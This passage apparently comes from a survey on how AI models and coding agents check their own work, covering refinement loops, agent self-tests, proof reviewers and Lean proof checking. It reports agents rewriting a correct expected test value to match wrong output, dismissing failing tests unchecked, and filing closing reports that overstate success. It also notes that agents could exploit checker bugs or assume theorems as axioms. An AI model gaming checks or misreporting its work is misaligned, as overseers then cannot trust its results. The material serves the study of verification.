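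The rollback depends on an accurate score. An error that the model finds convincing gets a low score, and the system may restore it after a successful repair. The third rule only requires the score to have settled, so it can stop the loop while the score is still high. A stable score does not mean that the output is right. The disagreement among fresh solutions also reflects the difficulty of the problem more than the quality of the version under review. If the system draws five new solutions each round, a change from five in agreement to three adds 0.16 to the score, which is enough to trigger a rollback by itself.

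The test favours the method in some ways. *CyberCorrect* uses its own set of 440 tasks, built with GPT-4, and most contain one planted error of a type that the system has a specific instruction for. On two public question sets, the system's lead over the best competing method was about half as large, at 3.2 points on each.

### Revising or starting again

When a verifier rejects a candidate, the agent can revise it or draw a new one. Revising is better if a revised candidate is more likely to be correct than a fresh one. In the earlier example, 10% of the rejected candidates are correct, so a revision produces a correct candidate with probability 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 52%, compared with 40% for a fresh attempt. If the repair rate were below about 37%, a fresh attempt would be better. Most of the repair rates in the studies above are lower than that, but the comparison somewhat favors fresh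 attempts, because a model is less likely than average to succeed on a new attempt at a question it has just got wrong.

Two 2026 papers from overlapping teams compared the options directly. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) drew eight solutions to each maths problem, put each through four rounds of rewriting, criticism and correction, and took a majority vote. This beat a vote among eight unrevised solutions in 18 of 20 combinations of model and problem set. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 29.4% to 58.0%, but the stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B only from 79.0% to 81.6%. The revised solutions took 104 model calls per problem, compared with eight for the unrevised ones. Bilal and colleagues note that the two methods used different amounts of computation, so the comparison does not show that revising is better than drawing more solutions.

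*Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) gave both approaches the same amount of computation. Its method revises each solution until a revision reproduces it word for word. Repeating the procedure would never change that solution, so the system then starts a fresh one, and a majority vote decides the final answer. An unchanged solution may still be wrong, and the method does not check for this.

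On three of five sets of maths problems, this method and plain majority voting were about equally accurate. On the other two, plain voting was more accurate by up to 7.3 points, because it could use about six times as many votes for the same computation. Most of the method's improvement came from resampling. The fresh solutions that replaced finished ones added 3 to 6 points, while revising the initial solutions added at most 2.5.

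For each model and set of problems, the paper's net repair rate is the number of wrong answers that revision repaired minus the number of correct answers it broke, divided by the number of revisions. This rate had a correlation of 0.76 with the method's lead over plain voting. The method was ahead by 1.3 points on average when the rate was above 0.25%, but behind by 8.7 points when it was negative, and by as much as 20.4 points on a set of logic puzzles.

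The way the model revises also matters. The main method always chose the most likely next word and used the same prompt each round, which let solutions stop changing. An alternative sampled each revision at random, used a prompt that changed with the round, and continued until the budget ran out. On MATH-500, the alternative's accuracy fell from 79.3% with the smallest budget to 59.0% with the largest. The main method reached 84.6% with the largest budget.

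In one test, the main revision method took a median of 78.5 seconds per problem, compared with 176.5 seconds for majority voting at the same accuracy. It was faster because a computer can check in parallel which parts of a solution a revision leaves unchanged. This advantage applies when both methods are allowed the same amount of computation. When Bilal and colleagues instead gave both the same limit on sequential steps, majority voting matched the revision method's accuracy on MATH-500 with less than half the computation.

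## Terminal and coding agents: what an agent's own tests are worth

A model that only rereads its answer gets no new evidence. An agent at a command line can compile its program, run it and inspect the files it made, so the results come from the computer rather than the model. But the agent still chooses what to test, what result to expect and when to stop.

### Grading the first complete attempt

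Luo and colleagues measured how well ten agents check their own work on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Each agent attempted every task three times. To tell whether a check was correct, the researchers had to grade the work as it stood before the agent first checked it, because the agent may have changed the work before the final score was taken.

First, three language models read the record of each run and marked the earliest action after which the agent had a candidate. They also noted whether the agent then checked this candidate and whether the first round of checks exposed an error. A program then opened a fresh copy of the task, repeated the agent's recorded commands up to the marked action and ran the official tests. This worked for 98% of the replayed runs.

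In one task, the agent had to complete a formal proof that n + m = m + n. Its first full proof counted as a candidate as soon as it wrote the file, and the replay graded it as wrong. The agent then compiled the proof, got an error message about one step, rewrote that step and compiled a correct proof. This run counts as one in which the agent detected and repaired an error.

On average, the agents checked 99.53% of their complete candidates, although their standing instructions did not tell them to. They detected 61.43% of the wrong candidates and repaired 49.36% of the errors they detected. Candidates that a check flagged were wrong 92.65% of the time, but those that passed were correct only 51.52% of the time.

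Luo and colleagues counted even small checks, such as listing a folder to see that a file exists. The 99.53% therefore means that the agents nearly always checked something, which helps explain why passing a check meant so little. The table gives percentages for five of the ten agents and the average of all ten.

| Agent | First candidates correct | Wrong candidates detected | Detected errors repaired | Pass reliability | Final results correct |
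|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12 | 70 | 24 | 30 | 27 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32 | 63 | 55 | 54 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41 | 49 | 68 | 56 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49 | 58 | 71 | 67 | 78 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49 | 50 | 75 | 64 | 79 |
| Average of all ten | 32 | 61 | 49 | 52 | 57 |

Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest agent, detected a larger share of its own errors than GPT-5.5 did, probably because its errors were cruder. But a candidate that passed GPT-5.5's own tests was more than twice as likely to be correct, because far more of GPT-5.5's candidates were correct to begin with. The biggest difference was in repair, where GPT-5.5 succeeded about three times as often.

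The figures are less exact than their decimal places suggest. The three judge models were right 77% to 87% of the time on 20 runs that people had also labelled.

### The gain of 25.4 points

The average share of correct results rose by 25.4 percentage points, from 31.9% for the first candidates to 57.3% for the final results. Every agent improved, by between 14.6 and 36.5 points. This is a much better outcome than in most of the experiments where models reviewed their own answers without tools, and it shows that agents can improve their results substantially with imperfect checks.

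Part of the gain is ordinary debugging, since a first candidate can be a program that the agent has never run. An agent that had to submit without running anything might also have written its draft more carefully. The 25.4 points therefore measure the value of continuing to work after the first draft, which includes more than inspecting finished work.

The published rates can be used to estimate roughly where the gain came from. For each agent, the share of wrong candidates times the share detected times the share repaired gives the points gained by repairing errors caught in the first round of checks, which average about 18.5. Most of the other 7 points of the gain presumably came from wrong candidates that passed the first round but were improved later anyway. Runs often continued after a first-round pass, so the 51.52% describes that first verdict, not the reliability of the submitted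 work.

Luo and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.98 between agents' repair rates and their final accuracy. Successful repairs count toward final accuracy, and a more capable model is likely to score higher on both, so the correlation does not show that training an agent to repair better would raise its accuracy by a similar amount.

### Training a model to check its own candidates

A common way to improve a weak model, the student, is to train it to imitate recordings of a stronger model, the teacher, solving many tasks. In these recordings, the teacher checks its own candidate solutions, which contain different mistakes from those the student will make.

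Luo and colleagues had the student, instead of the teacher, work on each task until it had a complete candidate. The teacher, GLM-5.2, then took over in the same session, with an instruction to check the candidate, repair any fault and check again. Luo and colleagues kept only the runs that ended with a correct result and deleted the instruction, so that the student would learn to check without it. They trained the student only on the teacher's actions, with the student's own earlier work as context. They compared this with imitation of whole teacher runs on the same tasks, about 7,500 for each student. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on TerminalBench and on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues unlike the training tasks.

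| Student | Test | Before training | Imitating whole teacher runs | Learning from checks of its own candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | TerminalBench | 26.6 | 27.7 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | TerminalBench | 46.4 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | TerminalBench | 38.2 | 45.3 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Verified | 62.0 | 36.1 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | SWE-bench Verified | 70.5 | 64.1 | 72.7 |
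| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 65.7 | 53.5 | 70.0 |

The new method outperformed ordinary imitation in all six comparisons. Ordinary imitation lowered every student's performance on the unfamiliar tasks. All three students still scored well below the teacher's 78.7% on TerminalBench.

Better checking and repair explain only part of the improvement. On average, the gain from first candidate to final result grew by 7.2 points. The first candidates also improved by 5.5 points, although the students had never been trained to write them. After training, the students turned a correct candidate into a wrong result in fewer than 2% of runs.

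A separate experiment varied which model wrote the candidates in Qwen3.5-9B's training data. Qwen3.5-9B solved 33.3% of tasks after training on its own candidates and 29.2% after training on the teacher's. Training on candidates from two other Qwen models gave scores in between. This order supports the idea behind the method, but each figure averages only three runs, with a standard deviation of up to 5 points.

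### Why wrong programs pass their authors' tests

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, examined the tests that agents write. Their 17 tasks come from finite element analysis, in which engineers divide a structure into small pieces to calculate how it deforms under load. A program for this can run without errors and still produce plausible but wrong numbers.

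Six models working in two agent systems submitted 926 programs, of which 677 passed the independent tests. Hamdi and colleagues analysed the 249 that failed. Three language models classified the weaknesses in each agent's checks, and a fourth decided the 145 cases where they disagreed. The checks for one submission could have several weaknesses.

| Weakness in the agent's checks | Share of the 249 failures | Example |
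|---|---|---|
| Left out relevant cases | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested its program only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
| Relied on general properties | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took the symmetry of a matrix as evidence that the whole calculation was right |
| Shared an error with the program | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material property and used the same wrong meaning in its tests |
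| Changed the test or explained away the result | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output |
| Edited the program after the last test | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna changed a formula and submitted it untested |
| Allowed too large an error | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna's tolerance exceeded the expected movement, so an answer of zero would have passed |

Adding more test cases would help with the first weakness but not the third. Even if Kimi K3 had tested a hundred different loads, the program and the test would have agreed on all of them. In the fourth row, the test correctly showed that the program's output was wrong, but Kimi K3 resolved the disagreement by changing the expected stress, which was correct.

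These percentages describe only failed submissions. Nobody classified the checks behind the 677 correct programs, and many of those checks may have been just as narrow, so the percentages do not show how many failures better tests would have prevented.

Writing a good test is also a different skill from writing a good program. In a separate part of the study, models wrote tests that had to accept a correct program and reject faulty ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of correct programs (87.1%), but only 49.9% of its tests met this standard. For GPT-5.6 Luna, 54.1% of programs were correct and 74.3% of tests met the standard.

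A test can also pass for the wrong reason. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a repair to Django, a framework for building websites. Programs often hold output back briefly, and a "flush" command sends it at once. In one of Django's components, the flush command did nothing. The official test writes text, gives the flush command, writes more text and then checks whether a flush has happened at any point. A small Qwen model made every write trigger a flush but left the flush command broken. The test passed because of the writes, and the change also caused errors with outputs that can't be flushed.

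### Passing and failing tests that predict almost the same thing

In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested ten coding agents on software features that grow in stages. In one task, the agent first adds a command that starts a job, then a command that also waits for the job to finish, then support for uploaded files. The agent builds each stage on its own earlier code. Hidden tests grade every stage, but the agent never learns the results.

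The new behaviour passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time when the agent's own tests passed at the end of a stage, and 45.2% of the time when they failed. The rate over all stages was 50.4%, so the agent's tests gave very little information about whether the work was correct. These figures imply that about 77% of correct stages and 70% of wrong ones ended with passing self-tests. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that the work is correct by only about 1.1, while in Luo and colleagues' experiment it more than doubles them.

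Luo and colleagues recorded the first round of checks, before any repair, while Wang and colleagues recorded the last result, after the agent had repaired most of the errors its tests could reveal. The remaining errors are mainly ones that those tests miss.

When a test still fails at the end of a stage, the agent has also decided to ignore it. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended this way, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or existed before it. Running the same test on the code from before the stage would have settled whether the failure was older, but the agent had done this in only 23 of the 321 stages. Many of the dismissals may still have been right, since 45.2% of these stages passed the hidden tests.

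Earlier errors did the most damage. When an agent's own tests passed, they were right 71.3% of the time if the previous stage had passed the hidden tests, but only 24.5% of the time if it had failed. Agents didn't notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. The agents passed 62.7% of first stages, but the whole feature worked at the end in only 28.5% of runs.

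One of the researchers checked whether the hidden tests required things that nobody had asked for, using 60 stages in which the agent's tests covered every stated requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. The written instructions stated the expected behaviour outright in 34 of these stages, and in the other 26 it followed from the instructions or the existing code. An agent can test every requirement and still expect the wrong result for some of them.

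### Tests that only confirm

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write programs to check other people's solutions. Each program must accept every valid solution to a task and reject every wrong one. Nineteen models wrote programs for 222 tasks and could test each program on solutions they made up themselves.

One task concerned a Django bug that can be fixed in several places. An agent's checking program rejected any solution that changed certain files, although the task allowed such changes. The agent's sample solution changed a different file, so the program accepted it and the agent saw no sign of a problem. Yin and colleagues call this confirmatory self-testing. The agent confirms that its program accepts the solution it had in mind, but doesn't check whether the task requires the program's other conditions. Testing more samples of the same kind wouldn't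 reveal the error, because they would all pass.

Of 16 faulty checking programs that Yin and colleagues traced in detail, eight had passed tests of this kind. The agents submitted the other eight, which had never accepted a correct solution. One of these searched for office products with a list of keywords that omitted headphones, so it found two products instead of three and rejected all nine valid solutions. Yin and colleagues chose the 16 to explain known failures, so these numbers do not show how common each fault is.

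The models accepted 21% to 70% of the valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of the wrong ones. Luo and colleagues' agents had the opposite weakness, accepting 90% of correct solutions but also many wrong ones. The difference probably arises because an agent that checks its own work sees only one solution, which fits its assumptions. When it checks solutions by others, those assumptions lead it to reject valid work. If a company uses these checks to select training data, a model trained on that data never learns the solutions they wrongly reject.

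Official graders contain mistakes too. Yin and colleagues had planned to include 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench but dropped them all, 35 because the grader counted skipped tests as passes. If the version of Terminal-Bench that Luo and colleagues used has the same fault, some of the candidates they counted as correct may be wrong.

### Reports that claim too much

People who delegate a task often read only the agent's closing report. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, took such reports from conversations between software developers and coding agents and compared them with records of what the agents had done. In a sample of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. They did not count a claim as unfaithful just because a test was missing.

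Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69.3% overstated the agent's success. The rest misreported what the agent had observed, credited work to the wrong file or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation. The sample includes only problems that a user noticed, so it may underrepresent errors that are hard to spot.

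The agents had usually done real work. One merged two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the changes to a different place from the one the user was waiting on. Another tested a plug-in with a stand-in for the program it belonged to and told the user that it should start normally, but the program hung on the user's next attempt. In both cases the tests had passed, but they did not cover what the agent claimed.

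Resolving such a problem took a median of three more user messages and about six minutes of recorded agent time, but a few cases took much longer.

Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, found the same behaviour when they had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite ten standard Linux programs from their manuals. Agents declared features complete when they had only started them, or said that someone had agreed to leave a feature out when nobody had. The rewritten version of *less*, a program for reading text files, accepted eleven options that had no effect. These faults went undetected through four rounds of review and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed, partly because some tests checked only that the program accepted an option.

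A separate check of the report can catch many of these claims. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report, the record of the work, and a procedure based on the kinds of error they had found. The model caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. With only a simple request to look for unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

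### Checks from outside the agent

In the spreadsheet system that Dastidar studied, a separate program recalculates the agent's formulas, so the main evidence doesn't depend on a model's judgement. A small model trained to check the results then compares the values with the user's instructions.

Because this check missed most of the faulty spreadsheets, it raised the share of correct ones only from 89.75% to 91.25%. That gain accounts for 1.5 points of the system's 11-point lead over the bare model. Of the 397 spreadsheets the check examined, 89.9% were already correct, compared with 91.8% of those it passed. Recalculation shows what a formula produces, but not whether it is the formula the user needed, and here a fallible model made that judgment. Dastidar expects that fixed rules would catch many of the missed errors, but had not yet examined those errors one by one.

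Anthropic advises engineers who work with its model Claude to let the agent run tests throughout a task, then have a second agent check the result without seeing the conversation that produced it, so that the assumptions behind the code can't influence its verdict. For repairs, Anthropic recommends that the agent first write a test that reproduces the fault and confirm that it fails for the expected reason. The engineer then blocks changes to the test while the agent repairs the code. Seeing the test fail first shows that it can fail, unlike Roxanne's comparison of her fuel gauge with itself. Blocking changes to the test would have stopped Kimi K3 from replacing the correct stress. Neither step helps if the expected value was wrong from the start.

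Hamdi and colleagues' results give this advice some support. They had one model write the program and another write tests from the task description and decide when to submit. The second model did not see the source code or the first model's conversation. In one case, the tester, GPT-6 Astra, shifted a whole simulated structure sideways and found that a point inside it ended up in the wrong place. Claude Fable 5.1 traced this to a wrong derivative in its program and corrected it.

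GPT-6 Astra wrote 79 of 85 programs correctly when Claude Fable 5.1 acted as its tester, compared with 70 when it wrote each program alone in a single response. With the roles reversed, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 75 correctly, compared with 74 alone. Neither model could run its code when working alone, so part of either gain may come from running the programs. Hamdi and colleagues did not test either model as a single agent that could run and revise its own code, which is the comparison needed to measure the value of a separate tester.

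A second copy of the same model with a fresh context doesn't see the earlier conversation, but it still tends to accept its own kind of error, as Jin and colleagues measured with medical images. Shafique and colleagues had agents rewrite *make*, which builds software from its source files. The new version passed all the tests the agents had written and more than 20 reviews by agents with a fresh context, yet it could build little beyond a simple program. The researchers found the faults when they used it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages, and correcting them took about another week.

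Shafique and colleagues fuzz tested all ten finished programs and the standard versions written by people, feeding them random input to look for crashes and hangs. The AI-written programs were typically as reliable as the human-written ones and often more so, with fewer memory errors but more endless loops. Fuzz testing does not check whether a program's output is correct.

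## Mathematical proofs: fallible model reviewers and formal proof checkers

A mathematical proof covers every case, unlike program tests, which cover only some of the possible inputs. But a single false step can invalidate a proof, and a correct final answer does not show that the steps are sound, so a verifier has to check the reasoning itself. A language model can read a proof in ordinary prose and look for mistakes, or an agent can write the proof in a formal language and submit it to a proof checker.

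### One model as author and referee

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, sets six problems a year and asks for full proofs. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a loop in which the same model writes solutions and reviews them:

1. The model writes a solution.
2. It rereads the solution and improves it.
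3. Acting as verifier, it goes through the solution step by step and lists the faults it finds.
4. It reviews this list and deletes complaints that are mistaken (an optional step).
5. It revises the solution using the list, and returns to step 3.

The second step mainly gives the model more tokens for reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro was limited to 32,768 reasoning tokens per request, and it nearly always used them all in the first step.

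The verifier sorts faults into two kinds. A critical error breaks the logic, such as concluding from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D. With 5 > 4 and 3 > 1, this would give 2 > 3. The verifier then skips every step that depends on the error. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks a proper argument. The verifier treats the step as true and continues, so that one gap does not hide later faults. The loop accepts a solution only if it passes five reviews in a row, and stops without one if serious faults persist.

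With the loop, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad, or 83%, although Huang and Yang report 85.7%. MathArena, a project that evaluates models on new contests, had tested the same models without the loop. Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%, with each model writing 32 solutions per problem and submitting the one it judged best. The comparison does not control for the amount of computation, because Huang and Yang could run their whole procedure repeatedly to get a correct solution.

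Better evidence comes from a university contest held after the code was published. MathArena ran the code with Gemini 2.5 Pro and graded its answers at 94.5%, which would have ranked third among the 434 human contestants. Gemini alone scored 57.7% and would have ranked 92nd.

Huang and Yang did not measure the verifier's error rates. Their impression was that it seldom missed a critical error but sometimes flagged gaps that a mathematician would find trivial. They argue that the loop tolerates such mistakes because a verifier that misses a fault in one round may catch it in the next.

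### What repeated passes buy

As with rechecking in a repair loop, repeated review works only if the verifier's errors vary from one review to the next. Suppose a single review has a 30% chance of accepting a wrong proof. The chance that five reviews all accept it is about 0.24% (0.3⁵) if their errors are independent, but 30% if they always return the same verdict.

The table also includes an intermediate case where the verifier never detects the fault in 10% of wrong proofs and accepts each of the others with probability 2/9. A single review still accepts 30% of wrong proofs. The last column shows how often a correct proof passes if each review independently rejects it with probability 0.1.

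| Reviews that must all pass | Wrong proof accepted, independent errors | Wrong proof accepted, one in ten undetectable | Wrong proof accepted, identical verdicts | Correct proof accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 90% |
| 2 | 9% | 14% | 30% | 81% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 10% | 30% | 59% |
| 64 | almost 0% | 10% | 30% | 0.1% |

In the middle case, five reviews remove nearly all the errors that repetition can remove, and further reviews mostly reject correct proofs. A single model does all the reviewing here, and the experiments with several judges showed that even panels of different models share errors.

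A long loop also makes it more likely that a wrong proof will be accepted. If a model writes 100 different wrong proofs of a problem it cannot solve, the chance that at least one passes five independent reviews is 22%.

### Training a reviewer, and a reviewer of the reviewer

A developer can train a better reviewer instead of repeating a weak review. Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek did this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). They had noticed that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to call the proof correct, even when a separate verifier easily found faults.

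The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems and had an earlier model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs 1 if complete, 0.5 if sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if fatally flawed. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the verifier to critique and score proofs, giving it a higher reward the closer its score was to the mathematicians' score.

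This reward gives a verifier full marks for correctly giving a flawed proof a score of 0, even if the fault it describes does not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second verifier, again on mathematicians' ratings, to judge whether the faults in a critique are real and justify the score. Huang and Yang's optional fourth step makes the same check using only a prompt.

When the first verifier's reward also depended on the second verifier's rating of its critiques, the average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the first verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the second verifier supplied these ratings, some of the rise may come from the first verifier learning to write critiques that the second rates highly, even if they are no better.

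The proof generator learned to assess itself in a similar way. It wrote a proof, a critique of the proof and a score, and received

0.76 × (verifier's score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score) × (quality of its critique).

The accuracy is 1 minus the difference between the generator's score and the verifier's. The table shows the reward when the critique gets full marks.

| Verifier's score of the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
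|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A generator that flags its proof as wrong gets a reward of 0.24 instead of 0, and it gets the most by fixing the error before submitting. But the reward measures agreement with the verifier, so a wrong proof that the verifier accepts can also get 1.00. This training can therefore make the generator miss the same errors as the verifier.

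As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, so the verifier needed new labelled training examples. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The verifier wrote several critiques of each new proof, and the second verifier voted on whether the reported faults were real. If the votes confirmed enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If the votes confirmed none of the reported faults, the proof received a 1.

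This procedure replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training. If every critique misses the same fault, the procedure can label the proof correct, and the verifier then learns to keep missing that fault. Rajput and colleagues' simulation had a similar lower limit on errors. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

### Sixty-four reviews of every proof

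In one test, the model revised its proofs of 31 problems from the 2024 olympiad shortlist until it gave itself full marks or had made eight attempts. The average score rose substantially as Shao and colleagues allowed more attempts. However, the final verifier assigned these scores, and the generator had learned from related verifiers.

Human experts graded the proofs from a test that used more compute. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and reviewed each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 reviews before any revision. It then took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight reviews, preferably ones that reported faults, and wrote a new proof from each proof-review pair. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 of its reviews.

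| Contest | Problems fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, for undergraduates | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The model scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human contestant scored 90. The proofs of the 20 solved problems had all passed 64 reviews, so the verifier can't often raise false alarms about such proofs. On the other four problems, the model usually identified the real faults in its own work.

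Four failures are too few to measure a false accept rate. Even if half of all wrong proofs passed 64 reviews, there would be a one in 16 chance that none of these four did. The results show that a trained reviewer can guide a search to correct proofs of very hard problems, but they are much weaker evidence of how far to trust a pass on a problem nobody has solved.

### Why Lean can be a sound verifier

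Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs. An agent can use elaborate tools to find a proof in Lean, including programs called tactics that search for the next steps. These tools don't have to be reliable, because whatever they produce must be translated into a minimal language and checked by a small program called the kernel. *What is the kernel?* explains that the kernel is kept small to make the whole system more trustworthy.

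The kernel applies fixed rules. One rule permits concluding Q from "P implies Q" and P, and the kernel checks that P is the same in both places. If a tactic has a bug or a model has misunderstood the mathematics, some step will break a rule and the kernel will reject the proof.

If the kernel works as designed, its false accept rate is zero, so it is a sound verifier for any formal statement it receives. False accepts then no longer limit resampling, because any proof that passes is correct, however many attempts it took.

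Lean rejects some arguments that mathematicians would accept, because it requires every step, even the obvious ones. The agent then has to spend time supplying the missing detail. When a model reviews and revises a proof in prose, a needless objection can lead it to rewrite a correct proof into a wrong one and then accept it. Lean would reject the wrong version too, so the agent can't end with a false result.

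The kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July, Lean (2026) fixed one that let a malicious program obtain a proof of any statement, including false ones. The official release notes list further fixes of this kind. A second checker, nanoda, does not use the same code and was not affected by the July bug. However, Ramana Kumar, who discovered that bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

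Two separately written checkers are unlikely to fail on the same honest mistake, but an attacker can aim at a different weakness in each. Lean's guidance on validating proofs therefore recommends stricter checks when someone may be trying to mislead the checker. These checks also seem prudent for AI agents, because an agent trained only to get proofs accepted would be rewarded for finding such a weakness.

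Another safeguard is to prove properties of the checker itself. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a complete Lean checker written in Lean, which lets mathematicians state and prove such properties of its code. It runs 20% to 50% slower than Lean's original checker and can check all of Mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the enormous theorem

Two projects from 2026 show how much a loop with a sound verifier can now do. Both translated known human proofs into Lean.

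| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Classification of finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Anthropic | Axiom Math |
| AI agents | dozens | dozens |
| Duration | 11 days | 24 days |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | 43.1 million |
| Original human proof | 129 pages | about 15,000 pages |

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. Its history shows how slow careful human review can be. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993, and a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap two months later. Wiles needed about a year to close it, partly with Richard Taylor's help.

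Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how agents running its model Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded with a shared platform that kept a graph showing which statements each proof depended on. An agent picked a statement from the graph, wrote a proof and submitted it to Lean. The run generated about six billion output tokens.

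According to Anthropic's timeline of the run, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote the one-line goal and occasionally commented on priorities, but contributed no other mathematics. The agents wrote the intermediate statements. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false statements early. On the third day, for instance, one agent pointed out that another had relied on a false claim about the coefficients of certain functions. The second agent checked, agreed and abandoned its planned proof.

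These reviews are as fallible as those in Huang and Yang's loop, but if they let a false statement through, Lean never accepts a proof of it, and the agents waste time trying to find one.

This matters because the final version of the proof uses 29,511 theorems. Suppose a prose reviewer had approved each one instead, and each approved theorem had a 99.99% chance of being correct. If the errors were independent, the probability that all the theorems were correct would be only about 5%.

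The classification of finite simple groups is larger still. These groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry, much as primes are for whole numbers, and the theorem gives a complete list of them. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed the agents, so people had a larger role than in Anthropic's run.

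The translation exposed many errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints or missing assumptions, but 34 departures from the published record were more significant. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues took a different route around the faulty argument. These errors had survived refereeing and decades of use. Because the checker accepts no gaps, the agents had to deal with each one that affected their proof.

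According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the Anthropic result, but a great deal about what formalisation can do. Translating a known argument is easier than finding a new one because the agents have a plan that leads to the goal. Anthropic reports that Claude now also writes Lean proofs alongside many of its new results, and seems to use the partial proofs to test its ideas.

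### Proving the wrong statement

Lean checks a proof against a formal statement, and that statement may not mean what its author intended. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0, and division drops the remainder, so 1/2 = 0. An agent that uses natural numbers where the problem needs fractions can therefore prove that 1/2 + 1/2 = 0. The proof is valid for Lean's natural-number division but doesn't establish anything about fractions.

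A mistranslation that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous than one that makes it false, because a weaker statement is easier to prove, while a false one is usually noticed when no proof passes. Suppose 80 of 100 formal statements are faithful, 10 are false and 10 are too weak. If an agent proves 30% of the faithful ones and 90% of the weak ones, it has 24 faithful theorems and 9 weak ones. Bad translations make up 20% of the original statements but 27% of the proved theorems, although the checker made no mistakes.

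The safest remedy is to set the theorem statement before the agent starts. Lean's *Comparator* program takes a trusted file containing the goal and a second file containing the proposed proof. It checks that both contain the same statement, that the kernel accepts the proof, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. Without the last check, an agent could assume the theorem as an axiom. Anthropic used such a comparison to confirm that its agents had proved Fermat's Last Theorem as Mathlib states it.

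This protection weakens when the task leaves a definition to the agent. Suppose the agent has to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, by filling in a blank with a statement and proving that statement equivalent to the hypothesis. The intended entry is "true" or "false", but the agent could enter the hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one line. Comparator's documentation therefore requires an additional reviewer, possibly a person, for such tasks.

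How much a person has to read also depends on the theorem. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem needs only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a person can check it in a minute without reading the definitions the agents invented for the proof. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups must define 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. If one of these definitions were too broad, the theorem would be easier to prove but weaker than mathematicians think.

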